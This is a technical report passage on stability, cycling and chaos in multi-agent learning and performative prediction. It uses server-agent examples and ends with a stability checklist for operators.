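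Smith concludes that data on military spending provide limited evidence of stable equations of this type. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending before the First World War as support for the equations, but Smith points out that pressures inside each country, or a shared response to a third country, would produce the same curve. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

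Fearon's objection has less force for learning agents, because many of them do not reason about each other. Chasnov and colleagues call a player that follows its own gradient myopic, meaning that it acts as if it could not influence what its opponent will do later. Richardson's equations are a poor theory of governments partly because governments can look ahead, which a myopic learner cannot do. The equations match such a learner exactly only for payoffs like those in the effort example. For a neural network with noisy updates, they describe average movement near a fixed point, and their coefficients have to be measured. Fearon's objection applies in full to an agent that plans around its rival's reactions.

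Even when the learners are as short-sighted as Richardson's countries, the people who choose them can act strategically. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that hand their pricing to algorithms and choose how fast these learn. A fast learner undercuts a high-priced rival sooner, but it also makes the rival's algorithm learn faster, which moves both more quickly towards the low competitive price. When the loss from lower prices is large enough, a firm does better with a slow algorithm. Changing the learning speed leaves the loop gain unchanged in a model with one number per agent, but in a model of full policies it can make a stable pair unstable, as in the processor and disk example. An earlier stability test may therefore no longer hold after an owner changes only the learning speed.

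## Checking whether learning will cycle or become chaotic

When one agent chases and the other retreats, Richardson's equations predict that the pair will settle if both have some restraint, but many learning agents have none. In the simplest example, one agent chooses a number $x$ and receives $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and receives $-xy$. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$. The Matching Pennies conflict over two disks has the same form. If the backup agent uses disk 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+x$ and the test agent uses it with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+y$, their expected rewards are $4xy$ and $-4xy$.

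Suppose both agents follow their gradients continuously:

$$\dot x=y,\qquad \dot y=-x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2xy-2xy=0$, so the agents circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance. A push moves them to another circle, where they stay. These circles are not limit cycles, because a limit cycle would draw the agents back.

Software learns in steps. With learning rate $\eta$, the updates are $x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta y_n$ and $y_{n+1}=y_n-\eta x_n$. Each step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it, multiplying the squared distance from the origin by $1+\eta^2$. At a rate of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent a step and doubles in about 139 steps, or a little over two turns. At a rate of 0.01, doubling takes about 13,900 steps, but the agents still move outwards. On the two disks, the spiral ends when the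 probabilities reach 0 or 1, so the agents end up switching between near-certain choices.

Whether the same two agents circle or spiral can also depend on how an engineer schedules their updates. If the agents take turns, so that the second responds to the first one's new choice, the quantity $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$ stays exactly constant and they remain on an ellipse.

### When only the average converges

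Over a full turn of the circle, $x$ and $y$ each average zero. An operator who logs disk use for long enough will find each agent on each disk half the time, as they would be at equilibrium, even if their policies never came near it. From the update rule, the average of $x$ over $N$ steps is $(y_0-y_N)/(\eta N)$, which shrinks to zero if $y$ stays bounded. In the unbounded spiral, $y$ grows exponentially, so the average does not converge.

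Many convergence theorems concern averages of this kind. A learning rule has no regret if, in the long run, the agent earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed action would have. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) cite a folk result that under such rules the frequencies of play converge to the game's coarse correlated equilibria, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. But Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, point out that guarantees about averages can hold while play itself diverges, cycles or is chaotic.

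An average is useful to a developer who trains agents in a simulator, then freezes and deploys the averaged policy. It is of little use for judging a live system, which runs the current policies. If the backup agent currently uses disk 1 with probability 0.9, the test agent can exploit that now, even if disk use looks balanced in the monthly log.

Agents that circle the equilibrium in the zero-sum game earn their equilibrium payoff on average, but agents in other games can earn less. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) contrasts the zero-sum case with its own model, in which the agents' interests are strongly aligned and they learn with fixed step sizes. It finds that chaos in this model lowers even the agents' average performance, because they keep failing to coordinate and use common resources badly.

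### The replicator equation

For agents with several actions, theorists usually replace the learning algorithm with a differential equation. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derive one from simple reinforcement learners. Each agent keeps a memory $Q_i$ of what action $i$ has earned. At every step the memory gains the reward $R_i$ and loses a fraction $\alpha$ of itself. The agent then chooses action $i$ with probability

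$$x_i=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours actions with a better record. For any two actions, $\ln(x_i/x_j)=\beta(Q_i-Q_j)$.

Now suppose that the agents interact many times before their policies change noticeably. Each reward can then be replaced by its average over the other agent's current policy, and the steps blur into continuous motion:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}=\beta(R_i-R_j)-\alpha\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}.$$

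Multiplying by $x_j$ and summing over all actions $j$, whose probabilities always add up to 1, gives

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\beta\Big(R_i-\sum_j x_jR_j\Big)+\alpha\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{x_j}{x_i}.$$

With perfect memory, $\alpha=0$ and only the first part remains. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model populations in which fitter types multiply. An action becomes more likely at a rate proportional to how far its reward exceeds the agent's average.

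The equation also explains why circling is so common. In a game given by a table, the reward for each of an agent's actions depends on what the others do, not on the agent's own probabilities. The replicator equation therefore has nothing like Richardson's restraint near an equilibrium where everyone mixes all their actions. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) shows that the roots that decide stability there add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative and disturbances do not die out exponentially.

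Real learners differ from this limit in several ways. Individual rewards are noisy. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it took, so it learns slowly about actions it rarely tries, whereas the equation updates every action at the same rate. The equation also assumes a game with a single state.

The replicator equation also omits step size, as the outward spiral shows. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three step-by-step models that all have the replicator equation as their limit. One describes selection within a species, one describes imitation, and the third is a standard online learning algorithm. Their behaviour can differ drastically even in symmetric games with two actions per player. Proving that the replicator equation converges is therefore only a first check on an algorithm that takes sizeable steps.

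### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Two agents with two actions each cannot become chaotic under the replicator equation. One number describes each policy, so the joint policy moves in a plane, where paths cannot cross. Each path must therefore approach a point, a loop or a chain of points joined by other paths. With three actions each, the joint policy has four dimensions, so chaos is possible.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in rock-paper-scissors in 2002. A win scores 1, a loss scores $-1$, and each player has its own payoff for a tie. If ties score 0 for both players, two replicator learners move around the equilibrium in a regular pattern that combines several frequencies. If a tie scores 0.5 for one player and $-0.5$ for the other, the game is still zero-sum, but some starting points lead to chaos. Sato and Crutchfield give an example in which the second player starts with the probabilities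 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Play is regular if the first player starts at about 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, and chaotic if it starts at 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60.

Sato and Crutchfield then let the agents forget slowly, with $\alpha=0.01$. Forgetting restrains the learning somewhat, and the agents can reach the equilibrium when the game is nearly zero-sum. In other games, learning can lead to limit cycles or chaos. With the first player's tie payoff at 0.5, learning ends in a limit cycle if the second player's tie payoff is 0.025 and in chaos if it is $-0.365$. Chaos occurs for a significant share of the tie payoffs they tried.

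### Complicated games and many players

To estimate how often learning becomes chaotic, Galla and Farmer (2011; journal version 2013) studied many two-player games with a large number of possible moves in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They found a large range of settings in which learning does not converge. The chaotic motion can have so many dimensions that the strategies are effectively random, and an observer would find no usable pattern in a log of past play.

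In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the method to any number of players. They drew the payoffs at random, held them fixed and let the players learn. The range of settings in which learning reaches a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity.

The kind of failure depends on how the players' payoffs are related. The 2016 version of the paper reports limit cycles and chaos when one player's gain tends to be another's loss. When payoffs tend to rise together, learning has many fixed points, and it is hard to predict which one it will reach. Complex behaviour also becomes more likely as $\beta/\alpha$ rises, that is, when players react strongly to past rewards and forget them slowly.

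These results describe what is typical when payoffs are random. Payoffs on a real server have structure, since a full disk hurts every agent and agents on separate machines do not affect each other. The conclusion about the number of agents changes when some agents do not affect each other.

### Why sparse networks can take more agents

In the model of Sanders and colleagues, every player affects every other. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) places the agents on a network. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its $N_0$ neighbours, uses the same policy in all of them and adds up its rewards. The payoffs are random, with a correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs in each game. At $\Gamma=-1$ every game is zero-sum, and at $\Gamma=0$ the two players' payoffs are unrelated.

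The agents use a form of Q-learning with exploration rate $T$, which follows the equation derived above with $T=\alpha/\beta$. In this model, exploring more is therefore the same as forgetting faster relative to how strongly the agent reacts. At a fixed point, each agent chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{R_i/T}$. As $T$ goes from small to very large, this choice shifts from nearly the best response to nearly random.

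A fixed point can be stable only if

$$N_0\left\langle\frac{1}{\left(T/\bar x-N_0\Gamma\chi\right)^2}\right\rangle\le 1.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the rescaled probability of an action at the fixed point, $\chi$ measures how far that probability moves in response to a small lasting push, and the angle brackets average over the random payoffs. The left-hand side works like a loop gain for random disturbances. Each agent receives disturbances from $N_0$ neighbours, and the bracket gives the factor by which an agent multiplies a disturbance's squared size when passing it on.

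More exploration damps disturbances by making the denominator larger. Competition also damps them. When $\Gamma$ is negative, the second term adds to the first because each neighbour's reply opposes the original change, as when one of Richardson's countries retreats from the other. Exactly zero-sum networks converge at any positive exploration rate under the continuous equation, and the exploration needed for convergence rises as payoffs become less opposed.

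The total number of agents does not appear in the condition. Adding an agent to a ring doesn't give the others more neighbours, so none of them has more disturbances to damp. In a fully connected group, however, each new agent adds a neighbour to every other agent. When payoffs are unrelated, the condition depends only on $T/\sqrt{N_0}$, so the exploration needed grows with the square root of the number of neighbours. Fifty fully connected agents need about five times as much exploration as agents on a ring, and five hundred need about sixteen times as much.

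Hussain and Belardinelli checked the prediction by running Q-learning for 75,000 steps on random games with 50 actions per agent. Adding agents moved the boundary in a fully connected network but not in a ring. With 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors on a ring, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for learning to converge. The condition is exact only for infinitely many actions and assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours. Some runs classed as failures could also have been converging slowly.

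A sparse network can still be unstable. In the earlier three-agent example, every agent has just two neighbours, yet the reactions add up to more than its restraint. The requirement grows with a square root because random payoffs partly cancel, but reactions that all push the same way do not cancel. Sparse connections only keep the instability from getting worse as the system grows.

### Future rewards and exploration

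All the games so far in this section have a single state. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study what happens when actions also change the state. Their agents are actor-critic learners: one part of each agent, the critic, estimates how much reward each action leads to, and another, the actor, adjusts the policy to favour the better ones. The agents receive a bonus of $T$ times the entropy of their policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For the log ratio $z$ between the probabilities of two actions, learning follows

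$$\dot z=D(z)-Tz,$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two actions' long-run values. The term $-Tz$ is Richardson's restraint. It makes old preferences fade over a time of about $1/T$ unless the favoured action keeps proving better.

Geng and colleagues use Matching Pennies with two states as their test case. In state A the first agent wins if the choices match, and in state B it wins if they differ. The state switches whenever the first agent plays heads. They first set exploration to zero and varied the discount factor $\gamma$.

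At $\gamma=0$ the agents ignore future rewards, so what they learn in one state doesn't affect what they learn in the other, and the policies for each state trace a closed cycle in a plane. At $\gamma=0.5$ future rewards connect the two states and the paths become more intricate, though simulated agents stay close to the equations. At $\gamma=0.95$ learning is chaotic. The maximum Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate, is positive, and a change of 0.001 in the starting probabilities eventually produces a different path. The simulations follow the equations at first and then diverge from them.

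With $T=0.1$, the exponent is negative at every discount factor tested. At $\gamma=0.95$, ten runs from different starting policies all converged to even odds in both states.

Geng and colleagues also prove that, without exploration, an equilibrium where every action has positive probability cannot attract all nearby policies. Learning may stretch a region of starting policies in one direction and squeeze it in another, but a weighted measure of its volume stays constant, so the region cannot shrink to a point. With exploration, a fixed point is stable exactly when $T$ exceeds the fastest rate at which $D$ alone would make a small deviation grow.

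The actor in their simulations learned very slowly, at a rate of $10^{-7}$, so step size had almost no effect, but it matters for faster learners. Near the equilibrium of the two-disk game, the log ratios follow the circle from the start of this section, with the restraint from exploration, $T$, added. Each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1-\eta T)^2+\eta^2$. At a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, $T$ must exceed about 0.05 to stop the outward spiral. At $T=0.1$, the distance halves about every 139 steps, the same number it took to double without exploration.

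Exploration also changes where learning settles. In the load game from the start of the report, two agents with $T=1$ settle at a heavy load about 77 per cent of the time instead of always. Geng and colleagues show that this shift can help or hurt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where any defection ruins the environment for a while, with $\gamma=0.9$, only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation at $T=0.5$, but all of them did at $T=1.5$. Larger values of $T$ made the agents' choices so random that cooperation weakened again. $T$ is measured in units of reward, so a value that works in one game cannot be copied to another with different payoffs.

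Convergence proofs for exploring agents usually assume that each agent's random trials are independent and private. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) examines two agents that estimate their gradients from random trials, in games where learning would otherwise reach a unique equilibrium. If one agent receives even a noisy signal of the other's current trial, it can make its own trials depend on that signal and bias what the other learns. Learning still converges, but to a different point, and making the trials smaller does not remove the bias. By the same algebra, two agents that accidentally share a random seed could bias each other.

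### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no learning rule in a large class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. The rules in this class are uncoupled, meaning that an agent's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the others' payoffs. They are also smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and make small disturbances at the equilibrium die out exponentially. For some games with a single Nash equilibrium, no such rule converges in all the games close to them.

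One of their proofs uses three agents in a circle, each of which is rewarded for choosing differently from the next. In equilibrium all three choose each action with probability one half. If the third agent's payoffs changed slightly, the first agent's equilibrium probability would change slightly too, while the others' would stay at one half. The first agent cannot see the third's payoffs, so when the others are at one half it must stay at any nearby probability it reaches, which means it does not correct its own deviations. The same holds for the other two agents, so the roots that decide stability again add up to zero. The argument does not assume that the agents are rational or even that they try to improve their payoffs.

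Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on information. They consider rules that can use everyone's payoffs, but where the next joint policy depends continuously on the current one alone, without chance or memory. In some games, every such rule either fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from some starting points or drifts away from equilibria it has reached. In the game they use, with three actions for each of two players, the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of joint policies. That space has no holes, so carrying every point smoothly to the loop would be like shrinking a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible.

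That game is degenerate, meaning that almost any small change to its payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. For nondegenerate games, the preprint gives a rule that does converge. The rule computes an equilibrium in advance and moves the agents straight toward it, slowing to a stop wherever no agent could gain by deviating. The only difficulty is computing that equilibrium, which no efficient algorithm can do in general unless two classes of problems, P and PPAD, are equal. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that no easily computed rule avoids this difficulty.

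Settling for approximate equilibria does not remove the problem either. Milionis and colleagues find a set of games in which no rule of their type has exactly the approximate equilibria as its long-run behaviour. A randomly drawn game has a positive chance of belonging to this set. Their method covers approximate equilibria in which an agent could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing its own strategy, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1.

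The theorems still allow some convergence. Uncoupled rules can converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and potential games. They can also reach correlated equilibria, in which agents condition their choices on a shared signal. Randomness helps too. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random rules, and Milionis and colleagues note that one of these converges to approximate equilibria.

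Memory is another way out. Toonsi and Shamma study higher-order rules, which give each agent internal variables besides its policy, for example to predict where its payoffs are heading. In the circling example, suppose each agent responds to where the other will be a short time $s$ from now. Then $\dot x=y+s\dot y$ and $\dot y=-x-s\dot x$, which gives

$$\dot x=\frac{y-sx}{1+s^2},\qquad \dot y=\frac{-x-sy}{1+s^2}.$$

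Looking ahead has produced the missing restraint, and the agents spiral inwards.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that, under a mild regularity condition, if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium at which every player mixes over all their actions, some uncoupled higher-order rule converges to it from nearby. They also show that the rule has to suit the game, by constructing pairs of four-player games with the same payoff tables but different connections between the players, where any rule that is stable at one game's equilibrium is unstable at the other's. Some equilibria require rules with unstable internal variables, and an agent using such a rule may fail to find the best action even when nothing around it changes.

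None of these theorems predicts that a particular pair of agents will fail to settle. Together, though, they mean that an operator cannot rely on a learning rule's general reputation for settling and has to check whether it settles in the specific game the agents are playing.

### A checklist

- Game type: establish whether the agents' rewards rise together, oppose each other or do some of both, and whether the equilibrium requires agents to randomise. If rewards rise together, run training from many starting points, since the likelier problem is a poor fixed point. If agents must randomise, identify what supplies restraint.
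- Learning rate: halve it and compare how fast deviations grow per step. If the growth falls to about a quarter, the steps are causing the spiral, and a little exploration may stop it. If it falls only to about half, the underlying motion is unstable, and smaller steps will only delay the result.
- Exploration: test the lowest level that the agents will ever use. Many training schedules reduce exploration over time, so agents that settle early may start to cycle later. Give each agent its own random seed.
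- Discount factor: use the value planned for deployment. A calm test with short-sighted agents is no evidence about agents that weigh the distant future.
- Number of agents: test with the full number, or show that extra agents do not add neighbours to the existing ones.
- Connections: draw a line between any two agents that affect each other, including through a shared processor, disk or budget. One resource that everyone uses turns a sparse network into a fully connected one.

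## Finding how much mutual influence learning can tolerate

The stability tests so far assume that the rules of the game stay fixed while the agents learn, but deployed policies can change those rules. If the backup agent slows the server every morning, people move their work to other machines, and both agents then face a different mix of jobs. Learning can still settle if the environment responds weakly enough to the agents' policies, so an operator needs to know how strong a response learning can tolerate.

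Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard form. A prediction is performative if deploying it changes the outcome it is about, as when a forecast of congestion sends drivers to other roads. Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $D(\theta)$. Retraining on that data gives a new model, which produces another distribution. In performative reinforcement learning, a joint policy $\pi$ determines the reward function $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$. The environment that responds to the policy can include other learners. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of autonomous vehicles, whose policy affects how pedestrians and other vehicles behave.

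### Stable and optimal policies

Influence strength is the smallest number $\varepsilon$ for which

$$W\big(D(\theta),D(\phi)\big)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert$$

holds for every pair of models. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, changing the model by one unit moves the outcomes by at most 0.3 on average.

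A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal for the environment it produces, so a learner that retrains on its own data has no reason to change it. A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more reward after the environment responded to it.

Suppose the backup agent runs $x$ processes and earns $(4-0.5u)x-x^2/2$, where $u$ is the number it has usually run. People move more files elsewhere when it usually runs more processes, which leaves less to copy. Retraining treats $u$ as fixed and picks $x=4-0.5u$. Starting from $u=0$, the agent goes to 4 processes, then 2, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2.67, where it earns 3.56. It would earn 4 by always running 2 processes. But an agent that does so sees in its data that running slightly more would earn more, because people have not yet reacted to the increase, so retraining moves it away from the better policy.

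Chen and Huang instead find the better policy by deploying slightly altered policies and measuring the reward after the environment has responded. They prove that their algorithm reaches a performatively optimal policy if the agent's bonus for randomness is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity. However, every measurement requires a real deployment.

### When retraining settles

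Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces after $\theta$ has been in use. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states the central result in one line:

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\phi)\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{m}\,\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert .$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much the slope of the learner's loss changes when the data shift, and $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If $\varepsilon\beta/m$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and the learner converges to a single stable model. In the backup example the ratio is 0.5, so the distance to the stable load halves with each round.

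When the ratio is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds. A stable model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-hard even when one exists. Computing Nash equilibria is hard in the same sense. But a particular learner may still settle, because the ratio describes the worst case.

### Four forecasters are one too many

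Suppose $n$ agents forecast a quantity, such as the delay on a road, and each simply repeats the last outcome. The next outcome is 10 minus 0.3 times the sum of their forecasts, because drivers avoid a road that they expect to be slow. If all the forecasts equal $f_t$, then

$$f_{t+1}=10-0.3\,n f_t .$$

With three agents, each round multiplies any error by $-0.9$. Starting from a forecast of 0, the outcomes run 10, 1, 9.1, 1.81 and converge to $10/1.9$, or about 5.26. With four agents the multiplier is $-1.2$, so the outcomes run 10, $-2$, 12.4, $-4.88$, and the swings around the fixed point of 4.55 grow by 20 per cent a round. Because a real delay cannot fall below zero, the delay on the road would instead alternate between 10 and 0.

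The four agents can recover stability by moving only part of the way. If each closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between its forecast and the last outcome, the error is multiplied by $1-\eta(1+0.3n)$. This lies between $-1$ and 1 if

$$\eta<\frac{2}{1+0.3n}.$$

For four agents the limit is about 0.91.

| Agents | Multiplier with full updates | Fixed point | Largest safe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
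| 3 | −0.9 | 5.26 | full updates are safe |
| 4 | −1.2 | 4.55 | 0.91 |
| 10 | −3 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −30 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Smaller steps help here because the outcome moves against the forecasts. If it moved with them, as when a forecast of a bank run makes people withdraw their money, the next outcome would be 10 plus 0.3 times the sum of the forecasts. Four agents would then multiply their error by $1+0.2\eta$, so it would grow however small the step, as in the runaway example of Richardson's equations. An operator therefore needs to know both the size and the direction of the influence to tell whether smaller steps will help.

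### From stability to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a richer version of the forecasting problem. Each of $n$ agents predicts an outcome $y$ from several features $\mathbf{x}$, as hedge funds might predict a price from economic data. Agent $i$'s model is a list of weights $\theta^i$, one per feature, which are never negative and add up to 1. The outcome is

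$$y=\Big\langle \theta^0-\sum_i\lambda_i\theta^i,\;\mathbf{x}\Big\rangle+\text{noise},$$

where $\theta^0$ describes how the features would drive the outcome without the agents, and the angle brackets mean that each weight multiplies its feature before everything is added up. The number $\lambda_i>0$ is agent $i$'s influence, which for a fund could be its capital. Write $\Lambda$ for the sum of all the $\lambda_i$.

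Each agent tries to keep its squared error small and treats the current data as given. In each round, it computes the slope of the error with respect to each weight, multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{slope}}$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Weights that reduce the error grow at the expense of the others.

Piliouras and Yu prove that this model has exactly one performatively stable point when no feature is redundant, and that this point is also performatively optimal. For fixed influences, the agents converge to it from any positive starting weights if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal. The theorem also requires some technical conditions, such as isolated fixed points. The proof uses a single quantity that decreases as all the agents learn in very small steps. Small finite steps stay close enough to the resulting path to end at the same point.

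Now fix the learning rate and raise the influence instead. With two features, one number $p$ describes each model, namely the weight on the first feature. If all agents start with the same weights and use the same rate, they stay identical, and $p$ follows

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t}{p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{a(p_t-p^*)}} ,$$

where $p^*$ is the stable weight and $a$ is proportional to $\eta(1+\Lambda)$. Close to $p^*$, each round multiplies the error by $1-a\,p^*(1-p^*)$.

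In their simulation the features are independent, with variances 3 and 7, so $p^*=0.7$ and $a=20\eta(1+\Lambda)$. The point is then stable only if $a$ is below about 9.5. At a learning rate of 0.05, eight agents with an influence of 1 each return to it after a small disturbance, but with nine agents their weight ends up alternating between about 0.57 and 0.83. Halving the learning rate raises the limit from eight agents to eighteen.

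With $\Lambda=14$ at the same rate of 0.05, the weight and the prediction error moved chaotically in the simulation. The chaos persisted when the agents estimated their slopes from small samples. A single number cannot move chaotically in continuous time, so the chaos depends on the size of the steps.

The general theorem covers two features that are not too strongly correlated. For any fixed learning rate, however small, there is a total influence beyond which the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again. A system can contain such a set while most starting points lead to a regular cycle, so the simulation is better evidence of what an operator would see, though it covers only 100 rounds from one starting point.

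### Why adding agents crosses the threshold

The two theorems are compatible because one fixes the agents and the other fixes the learning rate. Any given set of agents can learn stably if the rate is slow enough, but any given rate becomes too fast once there are enough agents. Each agent chooses a step that would be reasonable if it were correcting the error alone, but all of them correct the same error at once, so the total correction grows with their number.

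In the forecasting example, much of the instability comes from the agents updating at the same time. If they take turns, with only one updating each round, the swings die out. This holds for any number of agents as long as each one's own influence is below 1.

Adding agents is also harmless if it doesn't add influence. When ten funds split the capital that three used to hold, $\Lambda$ stays the same.

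Giving each agent more information can slow the growth of its regret bound as the number of agents increases. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies $N$ learners acting on one shared linear system and gives an upper bound on each agent's regret against the best fixed policy. If an agent sees only the state of the system, the bound grows with $N^2$. If it also sees the combined effect of the other agents' actions, the bound grows with $N$, and with further assumptions the dependence on $N$ almost disappears. These results assume that the agents start with controllers that already keep the system stable.

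### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learners affect their future both through the states they visit and through how the environment responds to their policies. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies both effects in potential games, where a single function gives what any agent gains by changing its own policy. The agents are in effect all trying to increase the same function, but that function changes whenever they deploy new policies.

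The analysis assumes that the rewards and the transition probabilities each change by at most a constant, $\omega_r$ or $\omega_p$, times the change in the joint policy. Under this assumption a performatively stable equilibrium always exists, meaning a set of policies from which no agent would gain by deviating in the game that those policies have produced. An agent might still gain if its deviation changed the game, but by no more than about

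$$\delta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\omega_r+\frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt{|S|}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $|S|$ is the number of states.

Most of the convergence results are best-iterate results, which guarantee that at least one joint policy during training was close to stable. That policy may not be the last one, so an operator would have to evaluate the saved policies to find it. A live system needs last-iterate convergence, in which the policies in use approach the equilibrium and stay near it. Averaging the policies is no substitute, because the averaged policy would produce its own environment.

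For ordinary independent gradient learning, Sahitaj and colleagues prove only best-iterate convergence, with an error that depends on the influence strength and does not vanish with longer training. Natural gradient learning, which scales each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, has a stronger guarantee, last-iterate convergence, but the proof does not bound how long convergence takes. A time bound is available only for a special class of games in which the agents' actions do not affect the next state.

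Their experiments agree with the theory on the main point. Stronger influence slowed convergence both in a game where agents must keep their distance and in a game about congestion. In the distancing game, the policies under the strongest influence ended up in a region of stable equilibria and may have oscillated within it.

#### Mixing policies

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when the environment contains other agents. In the two-disk conflict, for example, a test agent that always plays its best reply leaves disk 1 as soon as the backup agent's probability of using it passes one half. A tiny change in one policy then transforms the other agent's environment, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the response.

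One way around this is to judge a mixture of policies, from which the agents draw one at random for each episode. For prediction, Farina and Perdomo show that ordinary online learning always yields a stable mixture, even if the environment responds discontinuously. Mandal finds that whether the same is true of reinforcement learning depends on how stability is defined.

A mixture is locally stable if no agent could gain, to a first approximation, by shifting its choices in the states it currently visits. It is globally stable if no agent could gain by switching to any other policy while the environments stayed the same. Mandal proves that a simple kind of independent learner always converges to local stability, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds. This result needs no assumptions about the game or how the environment responds, but there is no such guarantee for global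 stability.

In Mandal's counterexample, an agent must survive a chain of stages to earn anything, and at each stage it picks action 1 or action 2. An opponent makes one of the actions safe throughout the chain, choosing either with equal probability, and the other action fails with some probability each time it is used. With ten stages and a failure probability of 0.2, an agent that picks each action half of the time at every stage survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. Favouring action 1 at a single stage gains as much when action 1 is safe as it loses when action 2 is safe, so the mixture is locally stable. Testing changes one stage at a time would therefore not reveal that the agent does better by picking action 1 at all ten stages. It then survives for certain half of the time and with probability $0.8^{10}$ otherwise, which averages 0.55.

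Global stability is achievable, up to a remaining error, in potential games and for a single learner whose influence on the transitions stays within a narrow range. But the guarantee applies to all the policies used during training taken together, not to the current policy.

#### Weakly coupled environments

Many environments mostly follow their own course. Weather and customer demand, for example, may matter much more to a system than anything its agents do. Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026), in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, measure how far the transition probabilities depart from a baseline in which actions have no effect. Their coupling value is

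$$\lambda=\varepsilon_\Phi+n\,\varepsilon_\varphi ,$$

where $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is the largest departure for the shared environment, $\varepsilon_\varphi$ is the largest for any agent's private state, and $n$ is the number of agents.

Each agent sees only a signal, such as whether the server is busy, and builds a simple model of how often each signal occurs. It then chooses the best actions under that model, and the agents' new actions change these frequencies. If $\lambda$ is small enough, and each agent's best action is clearly better than its second best near an equilibrium, the process converges. Every agent then acts optimally given its model, and every model matches what the agent observes.

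The amount of mutual influence that learning can tolerate depends on the game. In a two-agent example, Hamed and colleagues mix baseline transitions that are independent of the agents' actions with transitions that depend on them. The policies converge when the action-dependent transitions have 90 per cent of the weight, but the second agent's policy cycles when they have 100 per cent. They report that policies often converge well beyond the range covered by their proof, so a system that fails the proof's condition is not necessarily unstable.

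### One-sided influence

Influence can be very strong without causing instability if it runs in only one direction. In environment poisoning, an attacker alters a learner's rewards or transitions so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker's target does not depend on what the learner does, so the learner's changes do not feed back through the attacker. The learner therefore converges as it would in any fixed environment, but to the wrong policy.

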